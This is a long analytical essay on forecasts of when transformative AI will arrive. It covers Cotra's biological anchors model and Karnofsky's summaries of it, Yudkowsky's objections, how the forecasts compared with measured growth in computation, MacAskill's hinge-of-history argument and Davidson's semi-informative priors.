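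Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020 and asked people not to spread its key graphics on social media, because the report might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. A year later, Karnofsky published one of its charts on his blog for a general audience.

### The brain's computing power

Cotra took her figure for the brain from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), another Open Philanthropy report. Carlsmith measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. Brains don't do arithmetic in this sense, so he asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks equally well.

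One way to estimate this is to count signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and less than 10% likely that the task needs more than 10^21. He added that these estimates assume the right software, which might be very hard to create.

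Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run something as capable as a brain. Training it takes far more computation, and he did not estimate how much. Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times that, 10^16, because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

### From a brain-sized model to a training run

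For most of her anchors, Cotra used this equation:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths inside a neural network. The bracketed term is the number of data points the model has to learn from, which grows a little more slowly than P. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

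Cotra put F at 10^16 and, judging by the proportions of existing networks, P at about 3 × 10^14. In a worked example elsewhere in the report she set K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. Those values give about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each one takes a subjective year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the total is:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Her median for this case, after allowing for uncertainty in every input, is 10^38. GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10^23.

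Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model learning to predict the next word of a text gets feedback after every word, while one that has to become good at learning new professions might need months of experience before anyone could tell whether a change had helped. Cotra thought that transformative AI would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She took long horizons seriously because natural selection refined that ability over generations lasting months or years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

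She also listed ways around the problem. People can reward behaviour that tends to bring benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Long chains of reasoning may be divisible into short steps that a model can learn separately. And an AI may not need to be good at everything. OpenAI's system for the video game *Dota* won games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its superb reflexes in combat made up for mediocre strategy.

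One of Cotra's calculations shows how uncertain the effective horizon was. It assumes that a fixed proportion of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same proportion of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Nobody had measured this proportion. If it is 80%, the effective horizon is about 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, and the training run costs about 150,000 times as much.

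### Six anchors and their weights

Three of the six anchors apply the equation, with short, medium and long horizons respectively. The genome anchor also uses it, but with one parameter for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. It is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

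The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on direct counts of computation. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, from birth to about age 32, does 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI models learn much less efficiently than children. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10^41 operations.

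The costs below use Cotra's figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020.

| Anchor | Reference point | Median training FLOP | Cost in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood | 10^28 | $10^11 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | $10^14 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's size | 3 × 10^33 | $3 × 10^16 | 10% |
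| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | $3 × 10^17 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback in months or years | 10^38 | $10^21 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | $10^24 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | – | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a low weight because it suggests that companies could already have trained a transformative model for a modest sum, and none had. She ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft*, and discounted everything up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

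The other weights are judgements, and Cotra acknowledged that a reasonable person might choose quite different ones. She gave an 80% chance that the amount of computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone might say one third. She gave a 10% chance that even evolution's computation would not be enough, and thought 25% defensible. If it was not enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

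Matthew Barnett noted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was of what he called its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). This is an odd way to combine evidence, because a weighted mixture treats the anchors as rival theories, only one of which is right, so adding more anchors can easily make the answer vaguer. But in 2020 there was no obvious test for choosing between them, and a narrower range would have implied knowledge that nobody had.

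### When someone could pay for it

To turn computation into dates, Cotra needed to forecast three trends. The research group Epoch AI set out her assumptions in a 2022 guide to the report:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
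- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Her precedents for spending on that scale were megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

The assumption about algorithms later turned out to matter most. It came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from different years to match the performance of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less computation, equivalent to a halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been competing directly on that narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, let alone optimise for it. She said that she had done "very little research" on the subject and had given it the least time of her model's four main components,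 in a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

With these trends, the model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Karnofsky's version

Karnofsky's summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI: The "Biological Anchors" Method In A Nutshell* (2021), reduces more than 200 pages to the question of how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone could afford it. The cost depends on the size of the model and on the "task type", his substitute for horizon length. A task is expensive to learn if each attempt takes a long time, because the model needs a huge number of attempts.

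Karnofsky immediately corrected this oversimplification. An AI might get a million tries at reading half an essay and writing a good next sentence. It could then write a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever practising on whole essays. The central uncertainty in Cotra's report is therefore whether the most important tasks break down into short ones, which Karnofsky explained without an equation.

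Karnofsky put the current cost of training such a model at about a million trillion dollars, or $10^18, and imagined AI companies eventually being able to spend $1 trillion or more. He did not work out the date in the post, but Cotra's rates make it easy to do. To fall from $10^18 to $10^12, the cost has to drop by a factor of a million, which takes about 20 halvings. Cheaper hardware alone would need 50 years for this, until 2071. Better algorithms shorten the wait considerably:

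1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.73 halvings a year, or about 27 years

1/2.5 + 1/2 = 0.9 halvings a year, or about 22 years

Counting from 2021, the cost reaches $1 trillion between 2043 and 2048. Cotra's spending cap would not allow a trillion-dollar run until the American economy was worth $100 trillion, which at 3% growth would not happen until the 2070s. But by the late 2040s the cap would be a little under $500 billion, so the cost would need to halve only about once more. This adds a year or two, giving a final date between about 2045 and 2050. That is fairly close to the full model's median, even though this calculation leaves out every probability distribution.

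The $10^18 figure is reasonable, but the cost varies widely with how long each attempt lasts. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $10^18 buys 10^35 FLOP, which is a little above the median for the medium horizon and corresponds to attempts that last about a day. Karnofsky described attempts lasting "days, weeks, or months", and attempts lasting months would cost tens of times as much.

Karnofsky gave the report's conclusions as more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. These figures agree with the report, with some rounding towards caution. The model's probability passed 10% in 2031 and reached 50% in 2052, three years before his date. A straight line between those points gives about 20% by 2036, so "more than 10%" is true but about half of what he could have said. His 80% is rounded up from 78%.

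### What the summary left out and what it admitted

The chart in *Forecasting Transformative AI* has a separate curve for each anchor, but Karnofsky told readers he wouldn't explain what they meant. He described the evolution anchor and focused on the three neural-network anchors. The weights don't appear in the main text, but this omission matters less than it seems because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. When Alexander kept only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, the results barely changed.

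More seriously, the summary omits how much the top of the range depends on judgement. Readers did not learn that Cotra could imagine someone reasonable giving one third where she gave 80%, or that 10% of her distribution represents "never, or at least not this century". Without that information, "about 80% by 2100" sounds like a result of extrapolating trends, but most of the remaining 20% or so is the probability she assigned, before any extrapolation, to every anchor being too low or to the evolution anchor being about right.

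Karnofsky also left out the three rates. He listed "advances in both hardware and software" among the uncertain inputs, but he didn't say in the main text that algorithmic progress accounted for about half of the expected fall in cost, or that Cotra had hardly studied it. He singled out task type as the most contentious part, as the reviewers had told him. Experts did disagree most about task type, but the largest error turned out to be in another part of the forecast.

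In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called the biological anchors method complex, dependent on many very uncertain assumptions, and less trustworthy than forecasts of the climate or the spread of COVID-19. He acknowledged that computing power might not be the main bottleneck, since developers also have to find a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at something like scientific research. He said some reviewers thought Cotra's report was too conservative and that he was inclined to agree. But he had an "intuitive preference" for erring on the conservative side, and his dates ended up close to hers, with an even-odds date of 2060 that was slightly later than her own.

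### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades, published "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that no one can use facts about brains to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Alexander noted in his review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (2022), that Yudkowsky expected it sooner than Cotra did.

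He argued that brains and computer programs use computation differently and that how much a program needs depends on how good its algorithms are, so someone who does not yet know the right algorithm cannot use biology to work out how much computation it will need. Forecasters had also compared brains with computers before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used such a comparison to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

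Yudkowsky also did not believe that progress in algorithms reduces the computation a task needs at a steady rate. He offered the challenge of playing Go at a professional level using only the technology of 2006 and 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. The online index *Bio Anchors* reproduces this challenge from Alexander's account. At Cotra's rates, the computation needed would have halved three or four times in the ten years between 2006 and AlphaGo, so 8 to 16 times the computing power should be about enough to make up for the older algorithms. But researchers in 2006 were only beginning to work out how to train deep networks, and it is hard to believe that sixteen times the hardware would have been enough.

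If this is right, a forecast that assumes brute force will usually give a date that is too late. Researchers who cannot afford a method until the 2050s will spend the decades before then looking for a better one, and may well find it.

### The reply about bounds

Karnofsky answered his critics in two posts. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he said the method influenced his views on timing more than anything else that did not depend on trusting other people. He thought most of Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions about how transformative AI would come about that Cotra had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he acknowledged most of the weaknesses people had pointed out, but said the method was still useful to him because it sets limits on the plausible dates.

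The reasoning is that training one enormous model by trial and error is an unusually crude way to build AI, and that AI would arrive earlier if someone found a cleverer way. Epoch AI therefore calls the year in which the crude method becomes affordable a "soft upper bound". On this reading, Yudkowsky's point about new paradigms only slightly weakens the forecasting method, because a better paradigm can only make AI arrive earlier.

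The argument could still be wrong in the other direction, because the crude method might not work at any scale or computation might stop getting cheaper. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people can eventually afford to repeat the whole of evolution. That objection is serious for a claim about 2100 but less so for one about the next twenty years.

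The series uses the method as more than a bound, although some passages fit that narrower reading. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, for example, Karnofsky stressed that some of the report's most extreme requirements will probably become affordable this century, and that even the evolution anchor gives about a 50% chance by 2100. These points are enough to support his claim that transformative AI is more likely than not this century.

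But Karnofsky also introduced the method as the best available "best guess estimate", wrote that his own best guesses were similar, and put its probabilities in his summary table next to those from a survey of AI researchers. An upper bound supports the claim that the chance by some date is *at least* 50%, but not that it is *about* 50%. Karnofsky described brute force as the slow route, so if he had consistently treated the method as an upper bound, he should have moved his own dates earlier than Cotra's, but he moved them slightly later.

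### How the forecast has fared

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. She was now using a lower bar, AI that can automate AI research, and put more weight on short training horizons. In *AI Timelines*, a later discussion with the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, she thought companies would more likely than not use up the computation they could readily buy before they reached transformative AI, and would then have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Kokotajlo expected them to reach transformative AI before they used up that computation.

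Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Rerunning the model with the superforecasters' more cautious inputs pushed the date several decades later. In 2023, Davidson extended the model to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

By 2025, there was enough data to check the inputs. John Crox compared Davidson's version with Epoch AI's measurements and projections, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The measure that matters is effective computation, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate would produce roughly a 600-fold increase,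 and the observed rate roughly a 140,000-fold increase.

The errors are easy to locate:

- **Algorithmic progress was much too slow.** The forecasts had algorithms becoming 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 3. This accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.
- **Physical computation was somewhat too slow.** It grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that the other figures imply the forecasters expected. Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for companies changing how long they train their largest models.
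- **Spending and hardware prices were about right.** This is impressive, because in 2020 a billion-dollar training run was a bold thing to forecast.

The algorithm paper's estimate of progress was already too low, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, and she roughly halved that rate. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithmic progress looks much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the available improvements. The paper's figure came from matching a 2012 image classifier, which was an easy problem by 2019.

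The example of the $10^18 training run shows how much the speed of algorithmic progress matters. Only that speed changes between the rows, and hardware prices halve every 2.5 years in all of them.

| Algorithmic progress | Years for 20 halvings | Date, counting from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years (Cotra's slow rate) | 27 | 2048 |
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra's fast rate) | 22 | 2043 |
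| Halving every 16 months (the 2020 paper) | 17 | 2038 |
| Threefold improvement a year (measured) | 10 | 2031 |

Crox got a similar answer, 2030, by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model. In Alexander's view, the discussion in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Part of the reason, as the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out, is that she used single values for the price and algorithm trends when she should have used ranges. Her model includes enormous uncertainty about how much computation AI needs but almost none about how fast people will get it.

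The anchors are harder to assess. One can calculate when effective computation would pass each anchor's median, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and using the expected and measured growth rates.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
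| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates in both columns are surely too early, because neither rate can continue once training runs cost a noticeable share of national income. But by these figures, AI has already passed the median for the lifetime anchor without becoming transformative, which supports the low weight Cotra gave that anchor.

Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, but this conclusion is premature. His evidence is that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience each lesson in training requires. A model could learn mainly from short lessons and go on to do long tasks, as the short-horizon anchor predicts. Effective computation also will not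 reach that anchor's median until about 2028.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. The new paradigm he expected has not appeared, and progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra's method requires. But he was right that her dates were too late, and with his Go challenge he questioned her algorithm forecast, the assumption that failed. Nostalgebraist had also questioned it, in what Alexander describes as almost an aside.

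Alexander is judging Cotra's forecast mostly against newer forecasts. Measurements have shown that some of her inputs were wrong, and the case for an earlier date is strong. But it isn't settled, because transformative AI has not arrived and the remaining obstacles could still turn out to be ones that computation doesn't solve.

The error does little to weaken Karnofsky's thesis about the century, but it matters for what he asked readers to do. Someone who took 2060 as the even-odds date in 2021 could reasonably have planned on having four decades to prepare, but might have had about one decade according to the corrected figures.

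## Starting probabilities: is it too unlikely that we live in the most important century?

Bio Anchors gives a date for transformative AI, but many people would reject the date without asking how Cotra arrived at it, because the idea that our century will decide the future of the galaxy sounds too wild. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that this had been his first reaction too, and he devoted a post to it, "What's the Burden of Proof?". He suspected that such reactions usually come from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it very unlikely from the start. For example, a founder may have a good case that their startup will become the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any end up like Google.

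A starting probability, or prior, is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the detailed evidence. A claim with a low prior can still be believable, but it needs stronger evidence. Karnofsky considered several priors for his hypothesis, and they differ by many orders of magnitude.

### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought new technology would soon let people transform themselves and their surroundings, and that if they survived the next few centuries they could spread through the galaxy. Parfit did not argue for the claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, examined it and concluded that it was probably false. He named Karnofsky among the people who had most influenced the chapter.

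MacAskill was partly addressing his own movement. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he guessed that many of the longtermists he knew gave the claim a probability above 30%. (Longtermists think that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future.)

He defined the influence of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. This definition suits donors deciding whether to give now or later. At a 5% real return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so an altruist who doesn't mind when the good happens has a strong reason to wait unless opportunities today are much better than later ones.

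Karnofsky's "most important" differs from MacAskill's "influential". Karnofsky's two claims, about humans losing their place as the main force in world events and about a stable galactic civilisation, concern what happens, whereas MacAskill's definition concerns what people can knowingly achieve. MacAskill imagined a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, and he called such a time "pivotal" but not influential. This century could be the most important in Karnofsky's sense and still be a poor time to spend money, if nobody yet understands what would help. But Karnofsky's argument also needs this century to be somewhat influential, because he wanted readers to act.

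MacAskill gave two arguments against the hinge claim. The first is that the claim is extremely unlikely before one looks at the evidence, and that the evidence isn't strong enough to make up for this. If civilisation lasts a vast number of centuries, only one of them can be the most influential, so we would need a good reason to think it is ours. The second is inductive. People's ability to influence events has been growing, so we should expect later generations to have more of it than we do.

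The second argument is weaker against Karnofsky than it looks. If somebody fixes the values of civilisation for billions of years, later generations will have little left to influence, however clever they are. The trend continues only if such a lock-in doesn't happen first, and the two sides disagree about whether one will. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen criticised both arguments in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023) and thought MacAskill's definition of influence left important ambiguities.

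### From one in ten million to one in a thousand

Karnofsky applied a version of the first argument to his own claim. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years (500 to 50,000 centuries), depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and the chance that any given one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But he had also talked about civilisation lasting for billions of years, which would mean tens of millions of centuries and a prior below 1 in 10,000,000, compared with the 15–30% he was claiming.

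His main reply was that we are not at a random point in this history. We know that we live before any spread through the galaxy, about 10,000 years after civilisation began and within a century of the first programmable computers. Treating our century as a random draw would make sense only if we had no idea which century we live in. If there is going to be a galaxy-wide civilisation, someone has to launch it, and they will live near the beginning of its history, so the millions of centuries after the launch aren't candidates.

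So he asked when the launch might happen. It seemed reasonable to him to expect it at some time in the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance of happening in the next 10,000:

1 ÷ 1,000 centuries = 1/1,000

10% ÷ 100 centuries = 1/1,000

This raises the prior at least ten-thousandfold before considering any evidence about AI. I think the reply succeeds on Karnofsky's definition, where the important event is the launch itself. It is a weaker reply to MacAskill, because people living long after the launch might be able to do more good with a given sum than we can.

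Our early place in history can also be used to argue for the other side. If you reason as though you had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live, you would be very unlikely to find yourself among the very first if quadrillions of people were still to come. It would be much less surprising if they weren't, so your early position becomes evidence that civilisation never spreads. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument, and they disagree about whether anyone should reason this way. Karnofsky's reply depends on taking our place in history as a known fact and reasoning forwards from it, which is the more natural approach.

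He admitted that 1 in 1,000 was still about a hundred times too low. That figure is for the launch of a galaxy-wide civilisation, so it should be compared with the lower end of his range, 15%, which is 150 times higher. To close this gap, he pointed to the world economy, which has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, to a similar burst of scientific progress, and to how recently people began working on AI.

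Karnofsky didn't put a number on any of these. Growth at today's rate could last only about 80 centuries. If the launch were certain to happen in that time, and equally likely in each century, the chance of it happening in this one would be about 1 in 80, which accounts for a factor of about 12 in the gap. That estimate is generous, since growth could end without any launch. The other facts can't each add their full weight to this estimate, because rapid growth, rapid science and the invention of computers are largely the same unusual event.

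### Whether every view is wild

Karnofsky had introduced the basis for this reply in the opening post of the series. He admitted that claiming to live at such a special time sounds like a delusion of grandeur, but he thought the alternatives were no more ordinary.

One alternative is the "conservative" view that humanity will spread through the galaxy much later than Karnofsky expected, perhaps in 500 years or even in 100,000. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, and he noted that the difference between the two views is less than a pixel wide on a timeline of the galaxy.

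This shows that our *era* is remarkable, but not that our century is. If the launch comes at a random time in the next 100,000 years, the chance that it comes in any given century is only 1 in 1,000, even though all 1,000 centuries fit into the same pixel. Karnofsky accepted that the conservative view lacks the urgency of his own.

The other alternative is the "skeptical" view that humanity and its descendants will never spread through the galaxy. Expansion might be physically impossible, or nobody might want it. Settlements might not last, humanity might die out first, or another species might get there before us. Karnofsky gave these possibilities more than even odds, so he can't have thought it wild to believe that expansion probably won't happen. But he found it strange to be almost certain of this, because that would take great confidence about the limits of technology or about what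 people will choose over a very long time.

But someone can be very confident in a conclusion without being very confident in any one reason for it. Suppose the five obstacles just listed are independent and equally likely to prevent expansion. If each has a 13% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. With 30% each it is 83%, and with 50% each it is 97%. So a reader who finds all five moderately plausible can be quite sure that expansion won't happen, without believing anything extraordinary. Karnofsky could reply that 50% is far too high for some of them, and it surely is for rival species. Still, the sceptic's position is easier to defend than the title of the post suggests.

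The emptiness of the galaxy is Karnofsky's best evidence that our situation is odd. He said he would have found it much less strange to live in a crowded galaxy, or in a world where space travel and computers seemed hopeless. He thought the best analysis of the Fermi paradox was one favouring the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare. That would mean the hardest steps towards a galaxy-wide civilisation are already behind us. He said signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that whatever had kept other species from spreading would stop us too.

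So strangeness is a poor reason to dismiss Karnofsky's view in particular. But the post gives no reason to prefer his view to the conservative one, so the case for this century has to rest on other arguments. He later added that some people, at some time, will presumably live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any habit of thought that would reliably stop them from noticing. This is a fair warning about the harm of missing it, but it doesn't make it more likely that ours is that century, and the same habit would give the right answer in every other century.

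### The sunrise problem and the first trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone could reasonably predict about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined that this person had gone into isolation in 1956, when researchers at a Dartmouth workshop founded the field of AI, and had since received one update a year. Each update would report how many people were working on AI, how much computation they were using, and that nobody had yet built AGI.

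He started from a puzzle posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His answer was (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is four fifths after three sunrises.

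For AGI, each year without success counts as a failed attempt. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 65/66 chance of failing again the next year, and a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036. But Laplace's rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on arbitrary choices. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

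Davidson's solution was to let the user choose the chance of success on the first attempt, which he called the first-trial probability. He also let the user choose when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failure should lower the estimate. At his usual rate, a first-trial probability of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures.

His central value was 1/300. After 65 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is:

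1 / (300 + 65) = 1/365

The chance of failing for 15 more years is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379 ≈ 96%

That leaves a 4% chance of success. If nobody had tried before, the same first-trial probability would give 4.8% over the first 15 years. So 65 years of failure lower the estimate by less than one percentage point, because a few decades without success are no surprise if you already thought the work would probably take centuries.

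Davidson therefore argued that researchers' long record of failing to build AGI can't justify putting its probability much below 5% by 2036. Anyone who goes lower must have thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The reasoning is sound, but it also means that the result depends mostly on a starting estimate the user has to supply.

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

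To choose that number, Davidson looked at four groups of things that AGI might resemble:

- **Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He thought this the most informative group. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggested 1/300, equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century. His more optimistic reading gave 1/50.
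- **High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If the method gave all of these a high chance, it would predict an absurd number of revolutions per decade. He took this to mean a value below 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** There have been perhaps two, which implies less than 1/130. This is the nearest his report comes to treating "too wild" as a statistic.
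- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. The data are the best of the four, but he thought the comparison the least relevant.

Davidson called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thought someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He favoured the range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

The start date matters less than one might expect. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 if each year is one trial.

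| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Someone might choose 2000 because people could first afford as much computing power as a brain has at roughly that time, or 1650 because philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Someone might choose 5000 BCE because people have always tried to automate their work. The tiny probabilities for that start date depend on the assumption that a year in the Bronze Age was as good an opportunity to invent AGI as a year today. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the time before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the central figure rose back to about 3%.

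### Counting researchers and chips

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, because far more AI research happens in a year now than in 1956. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI as one trial. The field seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so trials were accumulating unusually fast. Counting this way raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

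In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and spending on the largest training run to rise from under $5 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. Those changes would mean many 1% increases in a short time, and the central estimate rose to 15%.

He then gave 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never happen. A simple average comes close to his answer:

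0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%

The full calculation also combines two start dates and gives less weight to any version under which AGI was likely before 2020. The result is 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%. He got 20% for 2100, using what he called crude forecasts of growth in research and computation after 2036. Counting only calendar years, with the 1/300 from the worked case, gives about 18% by then, so the longer forecast depends much less on assumptions about researchers and chips than the shorter one does.

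Karnofsky presented Davidson's report as a forecast made with as little information about AI as possible, but the third way of counting doesn't quite fit that description. Davidson took its price and spending forecasts from Cotra's draft, and he based its first-trial probability partly on her estimate of the computation in evolution and Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. He acknowledged that using the biological estimates departed somewhat from the spirit of his report. Someone who starts from Davidson's 8% and then treats Bio Anchors as new evidence therefore counts some of that evidence twice. Without the third way of counting, the simple average for 2036 would be a little over 5%.

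A more basic complaint is that invention isn't a series of trials, each with some chance of success. After Epoch AI published a visual guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a reader on the LessWrong copy objected that the idea of a "first trial" with a sensible probability makes no sense, and called the method useless. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a spread of guesses about how much effort AGI will take, and that the spread can be reasonable even if invention doesn't work that way.

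He also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These make success in the 1950s much less likely, as they should. When he held fixed the chance of success in the first century of research, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because the models assume nothing about how many achievements are still missing.

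The framework also ignores how good AI has become. Davidson pointed out that this would make its near-term forecasts too high, since AI in 2021 was plainly nowhere near AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, and that assumption turned out to be correct. So the method now gives a lower probability than it did in 2021, even though progress in AI has since led many forecasters to expect AGI sooner. This is acceptable in a prior, which is only a starting point, but the lower figure is not a good reason to feel reassured today.

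### "Not much lower"

Karnofsky reported Davidson's central figures correctly, with their ranges, and wrote that they were lower than his own estimates, "but not much lower". He concluded that the evidence about AI itself did not have to meet an enormous burden of proof.

The last column below shows how much the evidence would have to raise the odds to get from Davidson's central figure to Karnofsky's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and two thirds is odds of 2 to 1.

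| Date | Davidson's central figure and range | Karnofsky's figure | Increase in odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | over 10% | at least 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | about 7 times |
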